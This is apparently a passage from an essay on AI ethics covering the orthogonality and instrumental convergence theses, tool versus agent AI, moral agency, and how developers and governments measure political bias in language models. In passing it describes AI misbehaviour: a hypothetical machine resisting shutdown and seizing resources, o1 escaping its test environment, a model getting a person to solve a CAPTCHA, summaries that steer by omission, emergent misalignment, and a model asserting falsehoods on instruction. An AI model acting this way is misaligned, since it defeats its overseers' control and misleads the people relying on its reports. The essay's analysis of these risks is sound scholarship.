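In the best-documented case, a highway patrol officer stopped Kyle Olson in Montana and told him that something was obstructing his licence plate. But The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* quotes a government document, which Olson later obtained, showing that a Border Patrol analyst had reported "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". Police found marijuana products in the car. Olson was bringing them home from his job at a licensed cannabis farm in California. Prosecutors charged him with driving under the influence and possession with intent to distribute.

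In WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an interviewer objected to Joseph Cox, the journalist who broke the story, that the prediction had worked. Cox called this fair, but described an innocent driver in Texas whose car police had searched because of a similar prediction. One success and one failure are very little evidence of how well the system works. Judging it would require knowing how many stops found nothing, and how often police find drugs when they stop similar drivers without a tip. Border Patrol declines to discuss its methods, and would not tell 404 Media which financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants.

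The official reason for the stop can also hide the prediction that led to it. Ensign and colleagues' remedy depends on knowing how often predictions sent the police to a place, so that analysts can discount what the police found there. If an arrest record mentions only an obstructed licence plate, anyone who later uses it as data will take the arrest for a chance discovery.

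## Whether intelligence brings moral aims with it

A bank's model for predicting loan defaults only calculates a risk. A machine that can plan for months and carry out its own plans needs goals, so people can ask whether those goals would be moral. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that more intelligent AI will also be more moral. If that were true, nobody could build a very capable machine without a moral stance.

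### Goals and intelligence as separate dimensions

The orthogonality thesis contradicts the assumption that intelligence brings moral aims with it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a step towards another. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

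Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to reach a goal. A machine could use that skill to cure malaria or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

The thesis draws support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. Someone who believes that a stranger is hungry will share a meal only if they also want to help. If Hume was right, a machine could know everything about morality without being moved to act on it. Bostrom thinks the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. The machine might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without acquiring any beliefs that motivate action. Its design might also be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires.

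He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit called this preference irrational, but the man could still be very skilled at acting on it, for example by getting all his dental appointments moved to Tuesdays.

Current training methods also give the thesis some support. As Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), developers who use reinforcement learning choose a rule that scores what a system does, and the system learns to raise its score. This works for almost any rule. Some game-playing programs have learned to collect points very competently by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether a machine could learn a wide range of complex real-world tasks from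 just any rule.

According to *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, people defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible and then use it as a claim about what is likely. A brilliant surgeon who cares only about collecting bottle tops, for example, is possible but unlikely. Bostrom explicitly presents the thesis as a claim about possibility, though he adds that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values.

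That was a reasonable guess in 2012, but language models have made it less certain. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that the thesis doesn't apply to these models because they learn from text that people wrote, and so absorb human values along with human knowledge. This goes too far, since a model can learn what people value without acting on it. But training on human text is a good reason not to treat every point on Bostrom's graph as equally likely. The thesis shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims, but it tells us very little about how likely they are.

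### Whether reason leads to morality

Immanuel Kant held that more rational beings understand better what is moral and are more motivated to do it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, sets out three premises that would extend this idea to machines:

1. There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
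3. Any such agent that knows them will act on them (a strong form of moral internalism).

Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combined claim that moral truths exist, that a superintelligent machine would learn them, and that it would act on them. If this is right, a superintelligent machine built to make as many paperclips as possible would learn that this was wrong and stop.

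Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, who study what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, about 65% accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% internalism. The argument depends on both views, and given these figures, between about 7% and 41% of the specialists could hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

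Dung argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even if internalism is true. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. They could say the same of a machine that writes "killing is wrong" and then kills everyone. Under their theory, the sentence wouldn't count as a moral judgement, but that wouldn't stop the machine from killing.

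A Kantian can answer that understanding a moral truth changes what an agent wants, whatever anyone calls the judgement. *the domain of orthogonality*, another essay on Bostrom's thesis, argues that a large part of his graph would be impossible if moral truths motivate by themselves. Bostrom answers that a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it needs to understand such truths fully. The Kantian therefore has to explain why that faculty would come with skill at planning.

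Dung discusses a possible explanation from the philosopher Peter Railton, that learning to notice what matters morally may depend on the same abilities as learning to notice what matters for other purposes. Cognitive deficits in psychopaths are some evidence for this. Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. This is weak evidence about machines, because the scientists who did not support it had also grown up in human families and had colleagues whom the Nazis persecuted.

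Dung replies to Railton that answering moral questions well is different from caring about the answers. This distinction refutes the claim that a superintelligent machine *must* be moral. It is less effective against Railton's claim, which is only that intelligence and moral sensitivity tend to develop together.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that much of this debate depends on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". The usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. "Intelligence" means general ability like a human's, only greater, in the first premise, and skill at achieving a given goal in the second. Müller and Cannon accept both premises on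 these readings but deny that they support the conclusion, because the premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. To escape human control, a machine would need something like the general's ability, and it is hard to see why a machine with that ability would never question its own goal.

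People who worry about AI expect a vastly improved program for the board game Go to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström replies that the program could consider that thought but would reject it, just as greater intelligence makes a machine less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If the program's only standard of better and worse is the number of games it wins, nothing is more important than winning, and it would judge a proposed new goal by the same standard. A machine whose goal is to have more paperclips would switch to protecting ecosystems only if that led to more paperclips, which it usually wouldn't. Häggström gives an exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy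 every paperclip unless the first one changes its goal, and promises it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does.

This explains why a machine with a fixed final goal would normally keep it, but not why a very capable machine would have one. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't see that other things are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that saw this would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes a machine can have a stable final goal of that kind.

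Müller and Cannon are right that general intelligence allows a machine to reconsider its goals. But they need a further premise, such as moral realism, to show that its new goals would be better. They even think there are some arguments for human extinction that a superintelligent being might accept.

Häggström also describes an intermediate possibility, suggested to him by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. A machine that reflects on its goals might settle on one of several stable ones, depending on the goals it started with. Its makers would then have some influence over which one it settled on, though less than if they could give it any goal they liked.

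### Indifference and its effects

A machine whose only aim is to calculate pi is indifferent to morality, but it isn't neutral in the agent sense because it has an aim of its own. It may not be neutral in effect either. A delivery program designed only to minimise travel time will send lorries past a hospital all night if that saves thirty seconds, and the patients lose sleep even though the program doesn't aim to harm them.

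Bostrom argues that the effects could be much worse if the machine were superintelligent. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These goals include staying in operation, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

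Suppose the pi machine calculates a billion digits a day and its owners plan to turn it off after 100 days, when it will have produced 100 billion digits. If it could keep itself running for 1,000 days, it would produce a trillion, and with ten times as many computers it would produce ten trillion. It therefore has a reason to prevent the shutdown and take the computers, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people.

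A modest goal may not remove the problem. A machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check that there were 32, because each check would slightly raise the probability that it had succeeded. Bostrom says this would happen only if the machine could keep checking without giving up anything that mattered to it. He also accepts that machines may have little reason to seek more resources if they can't get them easily, or if equally powerful rivals already hold them.

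The argument also implies that a machine's good behaviour is limited evidence of its aims. The pi machine might help its owners for years because they supply it with electricity, then turn on them once it could get more digits by doing so.

Critics question whether advanced AI will resemble the agent in this argument. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, traces that model to an idealised picture of human decision makers and proposes thinking of advanced AI as a wide range of services. A translation service that finishes a document and stops would gain little from still running next year.

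Heylighen makes two further objections. The first is that language models take their goals from users' prompts and lack the drive to survive, which living things have because evolution eliminated those without it. The second is that no physical computer could calculate the best plan in the real world, because there are too many possibilities to examine.

The second objection would also imply that computers can't play chess well, since no computer can examine every possible game. Yet chess programs easily beat the best human players. The first objection doesn't account for the source of the machine's reason to stay in operation, which in Bostrom's argument is its task. Müller and Cannon quote the AI researcher Stuart Russell's example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Still, Heylighen's point matters for short tasks, since a model that answers a question in ten seconds has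 little reason to resist being shut down tomorrow.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives two examples of systems that removed obstacles on their own initiative. OpenAI's o1 model escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. Another OpenAI model came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. These cases show that a system can take unexpected steps to complete an ordinary task, though they don't show a general drive to acquire resources.

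### A machine that only answers questions

One proposal is to build machines that give advice and never act on it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, for neglecting this option. He distinguished agents, which calculate the best action for achieving a goal and then perform it, from tools, which make the same calculation but only show a person the result. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and shows the best one, but the driver can choose another. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick anyone, because it isn't trying to bring anything about.

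*Tools versus agents*, a later post on the distinction, imagines an AI asked to prevent human suffering that comes up with two plans. One is to kill everyone, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If an agent scores the first plan higher, everyone dies. A tool would only print the list, and its users could cross out the first plan.

Karnofsky answered three objections. The first was that a tool would have to act to collect data, and he replied that it could work with the data it had and ask for more. The second was that an AI able to improve its own code would inevitably become an agent, but he thought its developers could stop the process after a set number of rounds and have a better tool. The third was that someone would build an agent anyway to gain power, and he replied that this called for security measures to stop them.

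The pressure to build agents has proved strong. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that a tool is at a disadvantage because it has to wait for a person. If human approval takes half the time of each decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. People may also contribute less as the software improves. In a form of chess where humans team up with programs, the humans' mistakes were increasingly deciding games by around 2007.

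A tool may recommend that it become an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the most efficient plan will use the owner's best resources, and the tool itself may be the best of them. *Aren't AIs just tools?* says that AI companies are now trying to make their systems act more like agents because customers want that.

Even a machine that never acts can influence decisions through what it reports. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Armstrong's warning that a summary might leave out a plan's main disadvantage or present the plan in the most attractive light. For example, if a city asked a machine for the best way to reduce road deaths and it found three plans, its summary could steer the city toward one of them by leaving out that plan's main disadvantage.

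| Plan | Deaths prevented a year | Cost a year | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild junctions | 8 | $24 million | Taxpayers pay more |
| Lower speed limits | 6 | $3 million | Drivers lose four minutes a day |
| Ban bicycles from main roads | 4 | $0.4 million | Cyclists lose their routes |

If the machine ranks the plans by deaths prevented, rebuilding junctions comes first. If it ranks them by cost per death prevented, the bicycle ban comes first, at $100,000. If it ranks them by deaths prevented but includes only plans that cost less than $5 million, lower speed limits come first. All three rankings are accurate, but a busy council that reads only the top line will adopt a different policy depending on which ranking it receives.

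The machine could show the whole table, but the table would still leave out the effects on shops, air quality and ambulances. The council can ask about these effects, as a driver can ask Google Maps for another route, but only if its members think of them.

Training could make the problem worse. Suppose councils accept the bicycle ban 60% of the time when the summary omits the burden on cyclists, and 30% when the summary mentions it. If the developers reward the program whenever a council accepts its advice, the program will learn to omit the burden. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the program has no wish to deceive.

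Good answers can also do harm when many people follow them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions Braess's paradox, in which adding a route slows everyone's journey. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city every morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow bridge that takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The bridge comes first on one route and last on the other. If the drivers split evenly, each bridge takes 20 minutes and every journey takes 65.

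Now a navigation app shows drivers a back street that takes almost no time and lets them use both bridges and neither wide road. A bridge never takes more than 40 minutes and a wide road takes 45, so the app correctly directs each driver over both bridges. When all 4,000 drivers do this, the journey takes 80 minutes. Any one driver who went back to an old route would take 85. The app has no aims and gives each driver the best available route, yet everyone arrives 15 minutes later than before.

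### What makes something a moral agent

An essay published by the IEET suggests that the value-neutrality thesis is attractive partly because there has always been a person to share the praise or blame for what a technology does. The thesis would be less attractive if machines acted on preferences of their own. But preferences may not be enough to make a machine a moral agent.

The philosopher James Moor distinguished four types of ethical agent in 2006. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, describes them with examples:

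- An *ethical impact agent* has good or bad effects, however it works. A digital watch, for example, helps its owner to be punctual.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical limits in its design. A cash machine refuses to pay out more than the account contains.
- An *explicit ethical agent* can identify a conflict between values and use ethical norms to choose a solution. Researchers have built prototypes, including two known as "Jeremy" and "W.D."
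- A *full ethical agent* has self-awareness, intentions, free will and a sense of right and wrong, as an ordinary adult does. Moor thought that no existing machine qualified.

The violence score in the earlier example is an ethical impact agent, and the alcohol interlock is an implicit ethical agent. Language models are harder to classify. Czyszczoń classifies most current AI as implicit because designers build in its moral behaviour as safety limits. But a language model can explain how a patient's privacy conflicts with a partner's safety and argue for a solution. This resembles what Moor expected of an explicit agent, though nobody had to turn an ethical theory into rules for the model.

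Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a moral agent doesn't need a mind. On their account, something is an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside cause, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can also cause moral good or harm. They don't conclude that people should blame it, since people can correct or disconnect a harmful program without blaming it.

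Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computers are moral entities but not moral agents. They matter morally because they carry their designers' intentions, but they don't form the intentions to act that agency requires. In the earlier case of the AI agent that gradually moved the probation service's visits from the west of the city to the east, Floridi and Sanders could call the program the source of a wrong, while Johnson would say that the company and the service did wrong by means of the program. Both descriptions allow people to correct the program.

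Floridi and Sanders's definition of a moral agent is much broader than the usual one, because it covers programs that can't act for moral reasons. The choice between the two definitions matters more when people start to assign blame. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson warns that calling machines agents could help designers avoid responsibility.

Martin Peterson, a philosopher quoted in Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI*, says that AI can produce the same decisions as people but can't make truly moral choices, because its decisions have a different causal history and it has no free will. Heylighen also thinks that language models have merely absorbed their values from human text and have no goals of their own.

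A different history doesn't settle the matter by itself. Children also learn honesty from other people's words and approval, and it can still become their own. A critic has to say what a person can do with such training that a model cannot. One plausible answer is that a person can question what they were taught, change their mind for a good reason, and give something up as a result.

A language model's skill at moral argument is poor evidence that it can do this, because the model learned from text full of such arguments. Dung's example of an imaginary professor shows that someone with no moral motivation can give good moral advice. It would be better evidence if a model working as an agent repeatedly gave up part of its assigned goal to avoid harming someone, including in cases unlike any it was trained on.

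Even then, the model might only have acquired a preference, like a dislike of coriander. People who dislike coriander don't think that those who enjoy it are making a mistake, but someone who thinks lying is wrong believes that everyone has a reason not to lie, including people who enjoy lying.

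## Whether a language model can be impartial between opposing views

A language model may have no moral beliefs and still favour one side when someone asks it about abortion or taxes. Fisher and colleagues argue that political neutrality in AI is impossible. They give several reasons, which don't all support the same conclusion.

### The case against neutrality

Fisher and colleagues point out that neutrality itself affirms certain values, such as tolerance and civility. They acknowledge that one kind of neutrality may be possible for people who accept that it rests on such values. Affirming these values doesn't stop anyone from being impartial, just as a football referee can treat both teams alike while enforcing rules that somebody chose for a reason.

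They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are a political position too. Suppose three parties want a top tax rate of 20%, 30% and 40%. A model that recommends 30% favors the middle party. It could instead explain all three proposals without recommending any. But someone would still have to decide which proposals to include. If a fourth party wanted to abolish income tax, for example, they would have to decide whether the model should explain that proposal too.

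Refusing to answer also has effects, but who benefits depends on who would have used the answers. On their account, silence isn't a safe option because it favours the stronger side. This happens when a tenant asks whether her landlord can evict her and the model won't answer, since the landlord has a lawyer and she doesn't. But if a rich campaign group asks for 10,000 letters to voters and its opponents ask for ten, refusing both requests hurts the rich group more.

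Neutrality is also hard to check, because nobody can be sure what effects an answer will have or fully know a developer's intentions. Miller's objection to Pitt applies here, because whether a model is neutral doesn't depend on whether anyone can prove it. No number of tosses can prove that a coin is exactly fair, but 1,000 tosses will almost certainly show that a coin is biased if it lands heads 60% of the time.

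The remaining reasons are technical. Models learn from text and human ratings that lean one way or another, and they generate answers partly at random. A model whose answers lean slightly left half the time and slightly right the other half would be neutral on average, but every answer would still lean one way. Fisher and colleagues describe completely removing bias as an unsolved research challenge, which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible.

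The argument works well against the claim that a model can rest on no values and have no effects, but it is much weaker against the claim that a model can be impartial between a stated set of views. If neutrality comes in degrees, as Raz thought, a developer can make a model more neutral without making it perfectly neutral, but has to say in what respect it is more neutral.

### Eight approximations

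Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality. Four of them apply to a single answer, such as a model's reply to a student who asks whether sixteen-year-olds should have the vote.

If a student asks a language model whether the voting age should be lowered from 18 to 16, the model could refuse to discuss it. This is clear and treats both sides alike, but the student learns nothing. The model could instead avoid the question by offering a related fact, but the student may take even a true fact as support for one side. Mentioning that most countries set the voting age at 18 may seem to support 18, while mentioning that Austria lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007 may seem to support the change.

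A third technique, reasonable pluralism, is to present every reasonable view. The model could explain that many sixteen-year-olds work and pay tax, and that most have never lived independently. It would also have to decide whether raising the voting age to 21, or having no minimum age, is reasonable enough to include. Fisher and colleagues warn that such answers get long and can make a weak view look as credible as a strong one.

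With output transparency, the model may take a side if it labels the answer as biased. It might argue for a voting age of 16 and add that this view is more common on the left. The label may not protect the student enough. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced the political decisions of even those people who knew about the bias.

Three more techniques apply to a model's behaviour as a whole. Uniform neutrality means giving the same answer whoever asks, and treating similar subjects, such as Trump and Obama, in similar ways. A model could meet this standard by giving everyone the same biased answer. Reflective neutrality means mirroring each user's views, so a progressive student would get the case for 16 and a conservative student the case for 18. No model can apply both techniques to the same question. System transparency means publishing a model's overall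 leanings, perhaps on a "political nutrition label".

The last technique, neutrality through diversity, applies to all AI systems together. Each system can be biased as long as people can choose among many with different biases, as newspaper readers can. In 2025, Fisher and colleagues thought people did not yet have that choice, because most models leaned liberal. Diversity would also do little good if nearly everyone used the same model.

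They then tested how models from 2024 and early 2025 handled different kinds of questions. When asked for political opinions, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time. Llama 3.3 took a side without saying so in 8.1% of its answers, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 20.8%. On questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time.

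The researchers counted those answers from Claude as failures because they had decided that a model should answer questions about universal rights directly. Someone who disputes one of those rights would probably call Claude the most neutral of the four. The test therefore measures how closely a model matches the researchers' own view of where neutrality should stop, which they call subjective. GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and a small check by two people found 75% agreement.

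### How developers measure a lean

A political lean in a language model matters more if it can change users' views. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the UK, covering 707 political issues. Conversations with the models changed people's views, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers had told the models to persuade, so the experiment can't show how far an unintended lean would shift opinion. But even a small effect could matter, because a lean that changed the mind of one user in a thousand would change 100,000 minds if the model had 100 million users.

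Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests a model for political leanings by asking it to help two opposing sides in the same way, such as by writing a persuasive essay in favour of each party's health-care policy. A second model grades each pair of responses, and gives a low score if one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. It also measures how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

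Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives even-handedness scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The table shows results for four other models on all three measures.

| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
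| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Llama 4 comes last on every measure, so it is fair to call it the least neutral of these four. Grok 4 and Opus 4.1 are harder to rank. They were nearly equal in even-handedness, but Grok refused less often and Opus acknowledged the other side more often. Someone writing a debate speech might prefer Grok, and someone trying to make up their mind might prefer Opus. This is a good reason to follow Dai and Xiao, who would keep several conflicting measures of neutrality, as they would for fairness.

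Scores have since risen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives an even-handedness score of 98.3% in September 2026, up from 94.9% for the previous Mythos model. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Even-handedness improved because the new model treated opposing sides more equally when asked for humorous political stories or asked to convince the user of a position.

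In these tests, one Claude model grades another. Anthropic checked the 2025 results with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% in a similar test with human graders. But two models that learned from similar text can agree and both be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

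I think a deeper problem is that graders look for evidence of similar strength on both sides, when the real evidence may be lopsided. If ten good studies support a claim and one weak study contradicts it, a model can get a high score by making the weak side sound stronger than it is. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate, so it may have to accept a lower even-handedness score on such a question.

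OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different test. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's view;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side;
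- refusing without a good reason.

GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses such as recipes and computer code, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were about politics, as many as 1% of the political ones could be biased. Stray and colleagues' definition of neutrality requires people on each side to approve of the answers, but neither company's score depends on their approval.

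### The US government's rules on "unbiased" AI

In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending, and his *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into purchasing rules. Under the second principle, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

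Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. A company that wants to sell them a language model must provide its usage policy, a technical summary of the model and guidance for users, and give users a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for the results of bias tests and for the standing instructions that shape the model's replies. If the company refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The rules exempt national security systems and expire after two years unless the Office extends them. In a May policy letter, the Department of Energy (2026) said that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models.

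The ban on *intentional* judgements requires neutrality of aim. A model that accidentally picked up a strong lean from its training text would not violate the ban, but it might still not be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool. The exception for judgements that users can find out about resembles Fisher and colleagues' transparency techniques.

One objection is that the order fails its own standard. *Executive Order 14319—Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025) calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) quotes the chair of Congress's Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Caucus, who traces the same principles to the unfinished promises of the Constitution. Because the two sides disagree about whether these principles are an ideology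 or a constitutional promise, an official who singles them out as bias has taken a side in that dispute.

The order was also vague. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it wasn't clear how companies could comply. Vought's rules later told them what to disclose but set no test or passing score, which leaves a lot to each agency's judgement. A fixed score would also have been a problem, because there is no agreed way to measure political bias.

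Some critics think the pressure has already changed how models behave. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's bias test to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* goes further and argues that the company is changing Claude to fit current political demands. It cites Anthropic's training of Claude to respect "traditional values and institutions". But Anthropic dates this kind of training to early 2024, well before the order, so the order can't have been the original reason for it, though it may have affected when the company publicised the work.

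### Values that appear in choices

A model can present both sides only while it is giving advice. When it acts as an agent, it often has to choose one. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang et al., 2025) describes an AI writing teacher, instructed to mark only technique, that finds a hidden cry for help about a student's home life in an essay. It can report the essay to a person or respect the student's privacy, but it can't do both. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 chose to report it, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not.

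The researchers gave more than 20 models 3,000 such dilemmas, called AIRiskDilemmas. They linked each option to values such as truthfulness or care, and counted each choice as a win for the values behind it. From these wins, they ranked 16 values for each model, using a rating system like the one for chess players. Privacy came first or second for all the leading models. Care was in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

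These rankings hardly changed when a model had more time to reason, and in most model families they were similar for small and large versions. They were also very different from the models' answers about their own values. When asked directly which values mattered more, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th, but it ranked first in their choices. So a developer can't learn much about how a model will act by asking it about its values.

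This evidence has limits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and linked the options to values, though people who checked 5% of the dilemmas mostly agreed with the links. The models' stated choices might also differ from how they would act with a real student.

Some of these patterns probably come from developers' decisions. Chiu and colleagues suggest that privacy ranks high because developers emphasise data protection. Other patterns are harder to explain this way. Versions of Meta's Llama 4 differ widely on care and freedom, and it seems unlikely that Meta planned that.

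*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, gives further evidence of unplanned values. The researchers asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models' choices fitted a single consistent ranking more closely. GPT-4o's choices implied that lives in some countries were worth more than lives in others, which its developers presumably never intended.

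Training on a narrow task can also change a model's conduct more broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. A model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class did not change in this way.

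The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind it. The experiment wasn't about politics, but it is a good reason for a company to repeat its bias tests after any further training. A model trained to write advertisements for one party might also answer questions about other subjects differently.

### Following instructions or following principles

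A developer cannot avoid choosing values by building a model that follows any lawful instruction, a standard at issue in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US military. Someone still has to decide which country's law applies and whose instructions count when the deployer and the user disagree. The design also treats everything legal as acceptable, which is itself a value choice.

Suppose a property company tells such a model to write 500 letters from invented residents who oppose a homeless shelter, in a place where this is legal. The model writes them and would do the same for the shelter's supporters, so it is impartial in one sense. But the company can afford many more letters than they can, so the model is unlikely to be neutral in effect.

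Anthropic's tests give a rough idea of what a very obedient model could do. The company keeps a "helpful-only" version of each model with less training to avoid harm. In a simulated social media campaign to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, this version of Mythos 5.1 scored a median of 29.5 out of 32. The fully trained version refused to take part. The tests are only a rough guide to an obedient model because nobody trained the helpful-only version to keep within the law.

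The other design is to train a model towards a published set of principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. The two documents overlap enough that Chiu and colleagues drew their 16 values from both. With this design, the developer makes the value choices openly. For example, Anthropic has trained Claude not to produce political propaganda or take sides on abortion. That puts users' freedom to make up their own minds above a campaign's wish to persuade them. Someone who thinks abortion is murder, or that banning it is oppression, may see Claude's reticence as a moral failure.

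People can object to published principles and check whether a model follows them, which they can't do with a preference nobody has noticed. But training a model towards a principle doesn't guarantee that it will keep to it. For example, Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false when a deployer's instructions called for it and the harm seemed low.

In practice, the two designs overlap. Businesses that build products on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy, so a chatbot built on Claude need not be even-handed. Vought's rules could also fit either design. They describe models as tools, which suggests the design that follows instructions, but they allow ideological judgements if users can easily find out about them, and a published constitution might meet that condition.

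## Makers' responsibility for what others do with the machine

Most people would blame the property company in the earlier example for its 500 letters from invented residents. The developer of the language model that wrote them can say that it only built the model. Any maker, from a cutler to an AI company, could use the same defence. It holds that someone answers for a harm, in the sense of owing an explanation and perhaps deserving blame, only if they meet four conditions:

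- *Contribution.* Something they did helped to bring about the harm.
- *Foresight.* They could have foreseen it.
- *Prevention.* They could have prevented it.
- *No intervening choice.* Nobody else, acting freely and knowing the facts, chose the harm after they had done their part.

One defence of makers is that users choose what to do with a machine, so its makers aren't responsible for what users do. This defence depends entirely on the condition that people aren't responsible for harm if someone else's choice comes between their action and the harm. If that condition is right, a maker who foresaw that a customer would choose to commit murder with the machine, and could easily have prevented it, isn't responsible for the murder. The defence doesn't apply when a machine does harm that nobody chose.

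### One knife and two customers

Suppose a shopkeeper sells a kitchen knife to a stranger, who uses it to kill a neighbour. Few people would blame the shopkeeper. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré explained why in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They found that courts and ordinary speakers usually trace a harm back no further than a free, deliberate and informed human act. On this account, the stranger caused the death and the shopkeeper only provided an opportunity.

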